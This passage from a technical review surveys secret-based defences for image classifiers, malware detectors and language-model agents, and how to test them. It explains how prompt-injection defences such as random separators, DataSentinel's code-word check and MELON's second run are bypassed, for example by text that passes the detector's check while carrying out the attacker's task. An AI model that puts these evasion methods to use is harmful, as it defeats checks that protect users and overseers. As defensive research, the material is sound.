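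Amich and colleagues tested three attacks that they call white-box, but the attacker had only the base network, which never answers queries, so these are transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.3 (about ten times the usual one), the first version of Morphence kept 41% to 45% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 1% for the base network. Under projected gradient descent it kept about 10%, no better than the base network. As with Sitatapatra, the defence looks good against the attack that transfers poorly. The second version of Morphence kept between 28% and 52% under projected gradient descent, depending on how sensitive the detector was.

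To find out whether replacing the pool helps, they built adversarial examples by querying the first pool and tried them on the next four, each of which had new random weights and new training images. On handwritten digits, about 87% of the examples that had worked on the first pool failed on later ones. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs, only about 21% failed.

StratDef (Rashid and Such, 2022), a system for detecting malware, randomly chooses a model to answer each query. Rashid and Such select the models in advance and include different types, such as decision trees and neural networks, because attacks transfer less easily between types. In one version, the probability of choosing a model is its rank divided by the sum of all the ranks, with the best model given the highest number. With five models, the best has a 5/15 chance of being chosen and the worst 1/15. The main attacker they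 consider is grey-box, meaning here that he has the training data and knows how the system represents programs, but doesn't know which models it contains. Against the strongest such attacker, StratDef's accuracy was 52.4% on Android programs and 100% on Windows programs.

### Four switching defences compared

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compares StratDef and Morphence with two other switching defences, DeepMTD and MTDeep. DeepMTD makes networks from a base network, much as the car in Song and colleagues' design does. MTDeep uses game theory to decide how often each model should answer. Rashid and Such also designed StratDef, so their comparison is independent only of the other three defences.

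The detectors represent a program as a long list of features, such as the system functions it uses, each marked present or absent. Attackers may add features, and for Android programs also remove some, but the malware must still work. The black-box attacker sees only the answer, "malware" or "benign", while the grey-box attacker also has the training data. Neither knows that the target switches models.

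In the strongest transfer attack, the attacker trains four substitute models of different types and keeps only the altered programs that fool at least three. In the query attack, the attacker copies features from harmless programs into the malware one at a time until the detector classifies it as harmless. The table shows the percentage of altered malware that evaded detection. The query-attack figures include a few defences that don't switch models.

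| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer, average | 56 | 12.9 | 50.3 |
| Black-box transfer, highest | 96.3 | 42.3 | 96.1 |
| Black-box queries, average | 72 | 69 | 90.3 |
| Black-box queries, highest | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Grey-box queries, highest | 99 | 94 | 100 |

Attackers defeated most defences within about 100 queries on the Android datasets and 150 on the Windows dataset. StratDef resisted best in some tests. Fewer than 1% of transfer attacks got past it on AndroZoo, and about 20% of black-box query attacks did on DREBIN, but the query attack succeeded much more often on AndroZoo.

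Two of the four defences rarely switched models. DeepMTD replaces its networks only when the system is idle, and MTDeep's calculated strategy was to use one model for every query. Rashid and Such also submitted each successful program 100 times, and it got through every time against every defence except StratDef. Against StratDef, transferred malware got through 95% of the time on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo. Blocking some of the attempts would be useful if the malware had to pass several checks, but if one pass is enough, a 53% chance per try becomes about 90% over three tries.

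These query counts don't apply to attacks on image classifiers. Adding a feature to a program is a much larger change than slightly brightening a pixel, so attacks on malware detectors need far fewer queries. A pool that lasts for 1,000 queries gives a malware attacker more than enough time but would interrupt many image attacks.

### How often to change

Changing the secret less often gives the attacker fewer draws but more queries in which to learn each secret. Suppose an altered image fools the device on 5% of draws, and the attacker submits it 1,000 times. If the device draws a new secret for every query, he is practically certain to succeed. If it draws one every 100 queries, he gets ten draws and succeeds 40% of the time. If it never changes the secret, he succeeds 5% of the time, but in 1,000 queries he could have recovered AI-Guardian's whole mask and no longer needed a lucky draw.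 In this example, changing the secret every 100 queries prevents the mask search and makes resubmission less effective, but a patient attacker can still submit the image once per interval for as long as he likes.

Rashid and Such sent one program to Morphence 10,000 times, watched for changes in the answer, and estimated from them that a pool lasted about 1,000 queries at most. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next change, or bring on a new draw by using up the current pool with worthless queries. Rashid and Such therefore recommend changing models by the clock or at random, independently of what users do, and assuming that attackers will discover settings such as the query limit. They also suggest watching for suspicious series of queries, because switching models doesn't reveal that an attack is under way.

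A device could instead calculate its random values from a secret key and the image. The same image would then always get the same answer, so an attacker could not get new random values by resubmitting an identical file. He could still get them by changing one pixel by a single brightness step. An attacker who holds a printed pattern up to a camera would get them automatically, since no two frames are exactly alike.

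## Secrets in defences for language models

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one continuous text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the model may follow them instead of its user's.

Developers have tried to stop this with secrets that the attacker can't see when writing the text. The secret may be a random separator around the untrusted text, a code word that the model must repeat, or a second task that shows whether something in the text is steering the model. Systems usually generate a new separator or code word for each request, so it is more like the random image changes described above than a key that stays with one device. None of these defences makes one customer's model different from another's.

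### A random separator

Many applications wrap untrusted text in fixed separators, such as curly brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the separators can put the closing one in his text, so that whatever follows it seems to come from the developer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposes polymorphic prompt assembling, which picks a pair of separators at random from a list for each request.

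Their strongest attacker knows the whole list of n separators and guesses one. They assume that a correct guess always works. After a wrong guess, the model may still follow the injected instructions, with a probability Pᵢ that depends on the separator. If P̄ is the average of these probabilities, the chance of a breach is

1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · P̄.

With 100 separators and an average of 5%, this gives 5.95%. With 1,000 separators and an average of 1%, it gives about 1.1%.

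In the first example, 4.95 of the 5.95 percentage points come from wrong guesses. A list of a million separators with the same average would only bring the risk down to 5%. The developer therefore gains much more from choosing separators that the model consistently treats as boundaries than from making the list longer.

The formula covers a single attempt. Suppose that wrong guesses never work, and that the system draws one of 100 equally likely separators independently for each request. An attacker who makes 100 guesses is right at least once with probability

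1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. If each attempt instead has an independent 5.95% chance, 100 attempts give him at least one success 99.8% of the time, the usual weakness of fresh randomness against repeated queries. An attacker with the list might also fit several closing separators into one text, which the formula doesn't consider.

Wang and colleagues looked for good separators by starting with 100 handmade ones and keeping the 20 that best resisted a set of strong attacks. They then had a language model produce variations, which gave them 84 separators with an average Pᵢ of at most 5%. Separators made of emoji never got a Pᵢ below 10%, while long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best. These qualities make a boundary clearer to the model but not harder to guess. The wording of the developer's instruction mattered even more. With the same list of separators,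 attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded between 21% and 95% of the time, depending on which of five wordings the developer used.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues tried 1,200 attack texts of 12 known kinds, five times each, on four models from 2024 or earlier. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33.4% of the time. The researchers used existing attacks and variations on them, and left adaptive attacks to future work. They didn't run the same test with one fixed separator, so we can't tell how much the random choice contributed.

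### A new separator for every request

The list of separators is public, and a separator that leaks in one answer remains useful to an attacker until it is removed from the list. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) therefore generates a new pair of separators for every request. A hash function turns the time, a session number and a fresh random number into an unpredictable code. Each separator contains 96 bits of this code, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ values, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing it in 100 attempts.

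One attack used disguised spelling and an urgent tone. On Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 88 of 100 runs with separators from the list and in 38 of 100 with new ones. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

The attack was a fixed text that contained no guess at the separator, so the improvement on Llama can't come from making guesses harder. A likelier reason is that the new separators all have the same clear form, with the word "BEGIN" or "END" and a long code, while those on the list vary. Testing one fixed separator of the same form would show whether this is right.

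Using a new separator for each request limited the damage from leaks, because a leaked separator is useless for later requests if the system never reuses it. The model can still leak the current separator, since it can always read it. An attack that inserted fake boundaries made the model repeat its real separator in 47% of runs when separators came from the list, but never when they were new. When the injected text simply asked the model to repeat the boundary, it did so every time in both versions.

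### Why an attacker may not need the separator

Instruction-set randomisation turns injected code into gibberish, but text placed between separators stays readable to a language model. Only the model's training and the developer's instruction can stop the model from following it. If the model obeys a persuasive sentence inside the separators, the attacker doesn't need to close them, so the number of separators makes no difference. In the formula for polymorphic prompts, Pᵢ measures this failure.

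Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how much this failure depends on the attacker's effort. They attacked 12 defences with methods that keep revising the injected text according to how the system responds. One defence, Spotlighting, uses special delimiters to show the model which text to trust. Attack texts from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the researchers' automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. Against a similar defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, one successful attack presented the malicious task as a necessary step in the user's own task, an approach that doesn't involve the separator.

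An attacker who forges a boundary may not have to get it exactly right. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that forge data instead of giving commands. For example, a stranger's comment on a software project might contain what looks like a second comment from the maintainer. An ordinary program would reject the forgery if its punctuation were wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted between 36% and 43% of such forgeries in structured records, even when the attacker used dollar signs instead of quotation marks.

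Choi and colleagues also tested random secrets on six models from 2025, both when the attacker guessed the secret correctly and when the attacker did not. For structured records, they added a random six-character code to the name of every field and told the model to trust only fields with that code. The attack's success rate fell from 31–43% to at most 3%, and it stayed that low when the attacker had the right code. Keeping the code secret therefore had no measurable benefit. The instruction to check the codes may have been enough to make the models more careful.

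On web pages, the defence replaced the numbers that identify buttons with random codes, and its protection there depended entirely on secrecy. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the model chose the attacker's fake button.

| Model | No defence | Random codes, attacker doesn't know them | Random codes, attacker knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 |
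| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3 | 0 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0 | 0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3 | 0 | 100 |

The secrecy gap for these attacks is between 60 and 100 points. On four of the six models, an attacker who knew the code did better than one facing no defence. The tests are small, with 157 cases across seven kinds of data, but they separate the effect of the secret from the effect of the rest of the defence. Most papers on secret separators do not do this.

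The codes helped less in complete agents, which read data and then act on it. They reduced the attack's success rate on an agent using GPT-5.2 from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an invented payment among a user's transactions. The agent included the payment in the total even though the payment's code was wrong. Nothing forced the model to check the code, so the attacker didn't need the secret.

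### A code word to repeat

DataSentinel (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects injected instructions by exploiting a model's tendency to follow them. Before the main model sees an untrusted text, the system tells a separate detector model to repeat a random seven-character code word and ignore the text that follows. If the detector's answer doesn't contain the code word, it has probably followed an injected instruction instead, and the system rejects the text.

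Seven capital letters allow about 8 billion code words, so guessing the right one is impractical. Liu and colleagues also trained the detector to be easier to mislead than an ordinary model, so that injections would be more likely to distract it from the code word. They followed Kerckhoffs's principle and assumed the attacker knows everything except the code word. In their tests, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of any one kind of injection.

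But the attacker doesn't have to know the code word, because the detector reads it in the same prompt as his text. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, wrote texts that tell a model to cooperate with the check if there is one and to carry out the malicious task otherwise. The detector then gives the code word whether it follows its own instruction or the attacker's. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the probabilities of these two outcomes, the chance that it misses the attack is

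ε₁ + ε₂.

Training the detector to be easier to mislead lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. For example, if the detector follows its own instruction 10% of the time and the attacker's 85% of the time, it misses 95% of attacks. If training changes these rates to 2% and 97%, it misses 99%.

In tests with 500 random code words, the attack made DataSentinel's detector output the code word 94% of the time on average. Choudhary and colleagues then tried seven kinds of malicious task. The detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of attacks for six of them, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarising text, which its designers had used to train it. The attack needed no access to the model's weights and no automated search.

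Nasr and colleagues bypassed DataSentinel in a different way. They had a language model write attack texts and trained it on the results. The texts were meant to make a system for judging a text's mood look for spam instead, or the reverse. The model got past the detector in every case, and the system did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence. The attack worked without extracting the code word. The successful text redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and the detector repeated the code word as usual. Nasr and colleagues tried only these two tasks, but Liu and colleagues had expected DataSentinel to work whenever the attacker's task differed from the user's.

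### A hidden second task

*MELON* (2025) describes a defence that checks what an agent does instead of what it says. The system runs the agent twice on the same outside material, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request that normally requires no action, such as writing a summary. If the agent tries to send the same email both times, the idea must have come from the material and not from the user. The system raises an alarm if any action c in the normal run is similar enough to any action h that it recorded in the second run:

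sim(c, h) > θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold.

This works only if the injected text has the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search got past MELON on Llama 3.3 in 76% of cases without any information about its design, although an attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no obvious reason to make his text behave differently there. By trial and error, the search found texts that caused the malicious action only in the run with the user's real request. When it was given the full paper and code, it soon found texts designed to make the action depend on the request, and its success rate rose to 95%. Human participants found 69 successful attacks.

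Hiding the design therefore lowered the success rate by 19 points, but most attacks still succeeded. MELON's secret is also part of its design rather than a key, since the neutral request appears in the published paper. A developer could draw a different request for each run, but an attacker could prepare text for any request that looks like a summary.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and many attempts because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. A secret may still stop an attacker who can send only one email and never learns the result. Neither DataSentinel nor MELON comes with a measurement of how many attempts an attacker needs.

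### Delimiters that the attacker may know

The learnable trust-boundary delimiters in *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also mark where untrusted text begins and ends, but the defence doesn't rely on keeping them secret. A language model turns every word or symbol into a list of numbers before processing it. Zhao and colleagues add four symbols to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instructions and of the untrusted data, and train only the numbers for these four.

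For each training example, they record the model's answer y⁺ to a clean text and its answer y⁻ to the same text with an injection. They then adjust the delimiters to make y⁺ likely even when the injection is present, and to reduce

−log σ(β[log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)]),

where p is the probability that the protected model gives each answer, β is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The expression gets smaller as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the hijacked one.

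The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one standard set of attacks, success rates for all four fell from between 55% and 94% to zero. On three other sets, the highest rates were 0.19%, 2.0% and 12.7%. The position of the symbols mattered. When the researchers trained four symbols in a similar way but put them all at the start of the prompt, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the symbols were at the boundaries.

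Zhao and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows all four delimiters and how the system uses them. He surrounds his instructions with forged delimiters to make them look trusted. His worst-case success rate ranged from 0% to 0.48% across models, and was at most 0.48 percentage points higher than a plain injection's on any model. This claim is stronger than DataSentinel's in one respect, because no leak can undermine it.

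But the attacks were weak. They followed five handwritten patterns that the researchers had also used in training, and the researchers did not use search or a trained attacker to improve them. The models were also small and dated from 2024. Results for StruQ, an earlier defence that trains the model itself to respect a boundary, give good reason for caution. StruQ kept the success rate on the first set of attacks at or below 1.4% in the same comparison, yet Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker had succeeded against it every time. An attacker could likewise ignore the learned delimiters and search for text that makes the model follow the injected instructions.

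A defence can also avoid needing a secret by not relying on the model to recognise boundaries. CaMeL, for example, tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what the agent may do with it. In Choi and colleagues' tests, its strictest version blocked every forged-data attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without protection.

### Different language models for different users

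Researchers seem to have published very little in 2025 and 2026 on giving each user or company a different language model so that an attack on one doesn't work on the others. The closest evidence is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether models with the same kind of training are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it has learned to refuse.

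Makers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text takes most of the computation, and a shorter second stage teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text and put each model through the second stage twice, which gave them 150 models with a billion parameters each. They tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared which prompts worked.

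| What the two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Success of one model's best prompts on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither text nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models had exactly the same pattern of weaknesses. The best prompts are the 10% that worked most often on the first model.

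Making copies by repeating only the second stage, which takes less computation, thus gave almost no protection. Repeating the pretraining made the patterns clearly different, but an attacker's best prompts still worked 93% as often. Pretraining also takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 processor-hours for one pretraining run of a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

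The models did have individual weaknesses. The most effective type of jailbreak remained the most effective in 67% of comparisons after a new second stage, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Subtracting the general strength of each type of jailbreak and the general difficulty of each request made the difference between sharing and not sharing a pretraining run much larger. An attacker can get around these individual differences by choosing prompts that work well on most models.

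The differences between versions may even help an attacker. Chang and colleagues could identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using its responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts. If a maker had distributed 75 versions and an attacker had all of them, about 1,000 queries would be enough to identify the one a victim was using. The attacker could then prepare the attack on his own copy of that version.

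The random seed that starts a training run would also make a poor key in the usual sense. When Chang and colleagues retrained a model from the same seed, the two versions' patterns of weaknesses correlated at only 0.84, barely more than with a different seed. Tiny differences in how processors calculate were enough to change the result. A thief with the seed therefore couldn't rebuild the victim's model, but neither could the maker, who would have to store every copy.

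All these figures come from small models and public collections of prompts. Nobody had tailored the prompts to one model, and prompts that were might transfer less well, but an attacker could also design prompts to transfer better. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent text in similar ways internally. They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks built on the imitation transferred better to the original. An attacker who faces an unfamiliar copy could therefore ask it only harmless questions and train a useful substitute on the answers.

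Companies that adapt a public model to their own needs each end up with a different model, though they don't do this for security. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a classifier to predict which jailbreaks of the public model will also work on versions adapted from it, then uses the predictions to improve the prompts. The attacker can study the adapted models' common starting point, as with the image classifiers that shared one original network.

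*PlanFlip* (2026) examines systems in which one language model plans a task and another checks the plan. If both use the same underlying model, an injection that misleads the planner also tends to mislead the checker, and the paper concludes that such systems need different underlying models to be secure. As with the server with two program variants, the variety is within one system, and every customer could still receive the same pair of models.

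## How to test a defence that holds a secret

An attack on a keyed copy can fail because the key works or because the attack is poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If the attacker used a wrong key, the test measured only how well one kind of attack transfers between copies. Any result obtained while withholding the key from the attacker holds only while the key stays secret. Several of the defences described so far passed their designers' tests but failed other people's because the designers had overlooked one of these points.

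### Ground rules

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to begin by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For the vault camera, the maker might assume a burglar who knows the design, owns one home camera and its key, can change each colour value by up to 8/255, and gets one attempt at the vault. Unless the maker states these assumptions, nobody can say which experiment would prove the maker wrong.

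Critics also have to respect the limits of the maker's claim. An attack with a budget of 32/255 doesn't refute a claim about attacks with a budget of 8/255, and an attack that uses the key doesn't refute a claim about attackers who lack it, though customers would want to know about both. But the maker can't rule out a method just because it is inconvenient. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

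Within the limits, testers should look for the attack most likely to defeat the defence they are testing. According to the guide, there is no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists, and standard attacks with default settings carry little weight because their designers tuned them on other defences. If an adaptive attack succeeds less often than a standard one, the testers have probably adapted it badly.

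*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last check. It tested Progent, a defence that checks each of an AI agent's actions against fixed rules before allowing it. Prompt injections from a standard collection succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack that the researchers wrote specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, which suggests a weak attack at least as much as a strong defence. The researchers are also cautious about this result, because they used a single handwritten template on a small model and didn't try an automatically optimised attack.

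The simplest check is to remove the perturbation budget. An attacker with no limit can replace any image with another, so the success rate should reach 100%. It didn't when AI-Guardian's designers tested their defence. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, which reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Neither method needs the key, so the check also works for attackers who don't have it. If the success rate levels off early or falls as the budget grows, something is wrong with the attack. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the testers stopped the attack too soon.

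Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

### Testing the attack first

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more demanding check. They plant adversarial examples in a model and find out whether the attack can discover them:

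1. They make many altered versions of a test image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. They keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
3. If the new classifier separates them perfectly, every version at the limit is an adversarial example, because it gets a different label from the original image.
4. They run the original attack on the new classifier.

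Evaluators also try about as many random changes as the attack uses steps, to check whether the planted examples are so common that any method would find one.

The attacks used to test 11 of 13 published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that stronger attacks broke the other two. If an attack fails the check, its results are not evidence that the defence is strong, but they don't prove that it is weak either.

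A defence with an alarm, such as Sitatapatra, needs two versions of the check. The attack has to find planted examples that don't set off the alarm in one version, and examples that do in the other. An attack that ignores the alarm might pass one version by luck but should fail the other.

A maker could adapt this idea to test how well attacks transfer between copies, by training several copies with the same key from different random starts. If an attack built on one of them rarely works on the others, a low transfer rate between copies with different keys is little evidence that the keys stop the attack. A test using Zhang and colleagues' attacks would have been open to this doubt, since few of them transferred even between copies that differed only in their training.

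*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistent tests can severely distort measurements of robustness. It describes AttackBench, which compares implementations of attacks under the same conditions and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Testers can use the ranking to help choose a standard attack to start from, but they still have to adapt that attack to the keyed defence.

### Making the test copies

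Before anyone can make test copies, the defence's maker has to define the set of possible keys and how likely each one is. AprilPyone and Kiya did this for block shuffling, but Carlini had to invent a rule for choosing AI-Guardian's keys.

The maker then produces, say, 20 copies exactly as it will make customers' copies, and reports the accuracy of each on ordinary images, because an average could hide a few keys that produce poor copies. The maker can publish these 20 copies with their keys, as long as no customer receives one of them.

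Publishing working copies saves outside testers a lot of effort. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined in 2018 as they did attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) chose 211 defences with public code, but could get the code for only 46 of the papers to run. They tested whether AI agents could break defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of the simplified defences written for teaching, but only 13% of those in real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21%. AI agents have improved greatly since these March 2025 scores, so a maker should include them among the testers.

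In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that the complex and partly hidden safeguards companies use to protect language models have clearly benefited users, but warn that such safeguards prevent outsiders from running rigorous, repeatable tests. A maker of keyed copies can avoid much of this conflict by publishing everything except the keys in use.

### An attacker with one other copy

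The weakest attacker in this plan owns one copy of the model and knows everything about it, including its key. He uses that copy to make an altered image, then tries the image once on the victim's copy. Testers should give him an attack designed to transfer between copies, which pushes the image well past the border between two labels. This matters because almost any defence looks good against an attack that stops at the border.

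Evaluators should vary the two copies, the attack method, the perturbation budget and the model on which they build the attack. The best model for building the attack may be one without a key. When Rusu and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary network, their keyed classifier still labelled 81.91% of the images correctly. When they combined attacks from 23 source models, including hardened ones without a key, accuracy fell to 37.04%.

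Twenty copies give 380 pairs, counting each direction separately. The maker should report the success rate for every pair and highlight the worst. With 100 attacks per pair, the worst pair will typically show 3% or 4% by chance even if every pair's true rate is 0.5%, so testers should retest that pair with fresh images. They should also add pairs with very similar keys, which a random sample may miss.

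Carlini and colleagues recommend combining different attacks image by image. If C(x, a) is 1 when the model correctly labels image x under attack a, and 0 otherwise, the accuracy over n images is

(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ C(xᵢ, a).

An image counts as safe only if every attack fails on it. This is the right measure of what a model can withstand, but it overstates what an attacker can do with one attempt, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which attack will work.

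The 75.64% accuracy that Rusu and colleagues measured with ten substitute keys is of this kind. An image counts as correct only if the victim labelled every altered version of it correctly. Each image had up to 40 versions, made with four attacks on each substitute. No single attack on a single substitute reduced the victim's accuracy below 83%. The higher figure applies to an attacker with one attempt, and the lower one to an attacker who can try all 40 versions. A maker should report both. All the attacks targeted one victim with one key, so they don't show how much the results would vary with the victim's key.

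### The same average in different fleets

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 devices and finds that 0.5% of attacks transfer, averaged over images and copies. Two fleets could share this average even if the successful transfers were spread very differently across images and copies.

In the first fleet, each attack fools 1 copy in 200, or about 50 devices, with a different random set each time. Practising on spare copies doesn't help the attacker, because an image that fools a spare copy is no more likely than any other to fool the next device.

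In the second fleet, 1 attack in 200 fools every copy, and the other 199 fool only the copy on which the attacker built them. He can build attacks on one camera, try each on a second camera and discard the failures. On average, he needs 200 attempts to find an image that fools all 10,000 cameras, and with 600 attempts he has a 95% chance of finding one. Real fleets are likely to be less clear-cut. Some attacks might work on a third of the copies, for instance, so he would want a few more spare cameras to identify the attacks that fool the most copies.

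The average also hides groups of similar copies. If the maker uses only 200 keys and puts each in 50 devices, an attack developed on one device might fool every device with the same key and no others. The average is again about 0.5%, but an attacker who knows which devices share a key can target only those devices. Nearly 40% of random samples of 20 devices would contain no two with the same key, and a test on such a sample would find no transfer.

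Testers can tell the first two fleets apart by recording which of the 20 test copies each attack fools. In the first fleet, about one attack in 220 fools two or more copies, and about one in 22 million fools five or more. In the second, one attack in 200 fools all 20. So the maker should report how many attacks fooled no copies, one copy, two copies and so on, as well as the average.

### When every attack fails

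A thousand failed attacks don't prove that the success rate is zero. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 1,000 attempts is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the maker can rule out a rate above 0.3%, but a rate of 0.2% is still plausible and would mean 20 devices per attack in a fleet of 10,000. In general, n independent failures rule out rates above roughly 3/n.

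Attempts to fool the copies are often not independent. If testers try 20 altered images on 50 copies each, they have 1,000 results but only 20 different attacks. If 1 attack in 200 fools every copy, a test of 20 attacks will include none of these about 90% of the time. Even if all 1,000 attempts fail, as many as 14% of attacks could still work on every copy (at 95% confidence). To find such attacks, testers therefore need many different attacks more than many copies.

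*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences with an AI attacker that tried to make language models reveal embedded secrets and changed its strategy in response to their answers. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that used ordinary program code to check the answers before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That would rule out a success rate above 0.02% if the attacks were independent, but they weren't, because the attacker developed new attacks from earlier ones. The result also covers only this attacker, and a person with a different idea might succeed on the first try.

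Random trials are bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker can search for such a fault instead of waiting for it to appear by chance.

### An attacker with several copies

The next attacker has several copies and builds one image that fools all of them. Following the copies' average gradient can miss such an image, as Dbouk and Shanbhag found, so testers should also run an attack that deals with the copies one at a time. They should increase the number of colluding copies from 2 to, say, 40, and measure success only on copies they didn't use to build the attack.

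An attacker who trains copies with his own keys is limited only by his computing budget, so testers should report how much computing they used.

The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. If the attack's success rate is still rising at 40 copies, the maker can't tell from the test how high it would be at 80. If the rate levels off, as it did at about 15% for the collusion attack on the later attractors, the maker has some evidence of a limit, but only for that attack.

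This test can take a lot of processor time. Forty colluding copies and 20 victims make 60 copies, which would take 3,600 processor-hours at the 60 hours per key that MaungMaung and colleagues needed. A maker who can produce only ten colluding copies can still run the test, but shouldn't make claims about larger groups.

### An attacker who can query the victim

Testers should next let the attacker send images to the victim's copy. He may run an ordinary query attack, try to extract the key, or submit images that fooled his own copy, one after another, until one also fools the victim's. Testers should vary the number of queries allowed from one to at least 100,000, and report results separately for devices that return scores and devices that return only labels.

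The maker of a defence should plot the attack's success rate against the number of queries, both for the defended model and for an ordinary model without a key. If an attacker needs 10,000 queries for either model, the key gives no protection. Testers should also report how many queries the attacker needs for a second image, since an attacker who has extracted the key, as happened with AI-Guardian, needs no further queries.

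Another useful test is to give the attacker a tenth, half or nine tenths of the key and measure how often the attack succeeds with each. If half the key works almost as well as the whole, the number of possible keys greatly overstates how hard it is to extract enough of the key to succeed.

*RATION* (2026) tests a defence for AI agents against an attacker who is given the user's request, the goal of the attack, the list of available tools and a description of the defence, and who may run the agent up to 200 times per task. The researchers adapted their attacks only to their own defence, and warn that their results may understate the weaknesses of the defences they compare it with. Comparisons between keyed defences need the same warning unless testers have adapted the attack to each one.

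An attacker's success rate over many attempts is hard to predict from the success rate of a single attempt. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from 2025. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Testers therefore have to measure how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

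### A leaked key

The strongest attacker has the victim's key and all the weights. Testers run a gradient attack through the complete defence, vary the perturbation budget, and report the remaining accuracy and the secrecy gap.

Testers should attack a copy whose key they know early on, even though only the strongest attacker would have the key. Carlini and colleagues advise a similar order for defences that use randomness: fix the random values, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually. If an attack fails even when it uses a copy's key, its failure without the key is not evidence that the defence works, unless other tests have shown that the model is robust on its own. Such tests are easier with a fixed key than with fresh randomness, which is partly why Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness.

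A maker also needs to know what happens after a leak. Testers should replace the key, time the whole process and try the old attacks on the new copy. In Shan and colleagues' tests of retrained networks, most attacks still worked after the replacement. Testers should report the processor-hours per key, the size of the update, and how long it takes to reach every device. The new copy must also pass the earlier tests, since some keys protect better than others.

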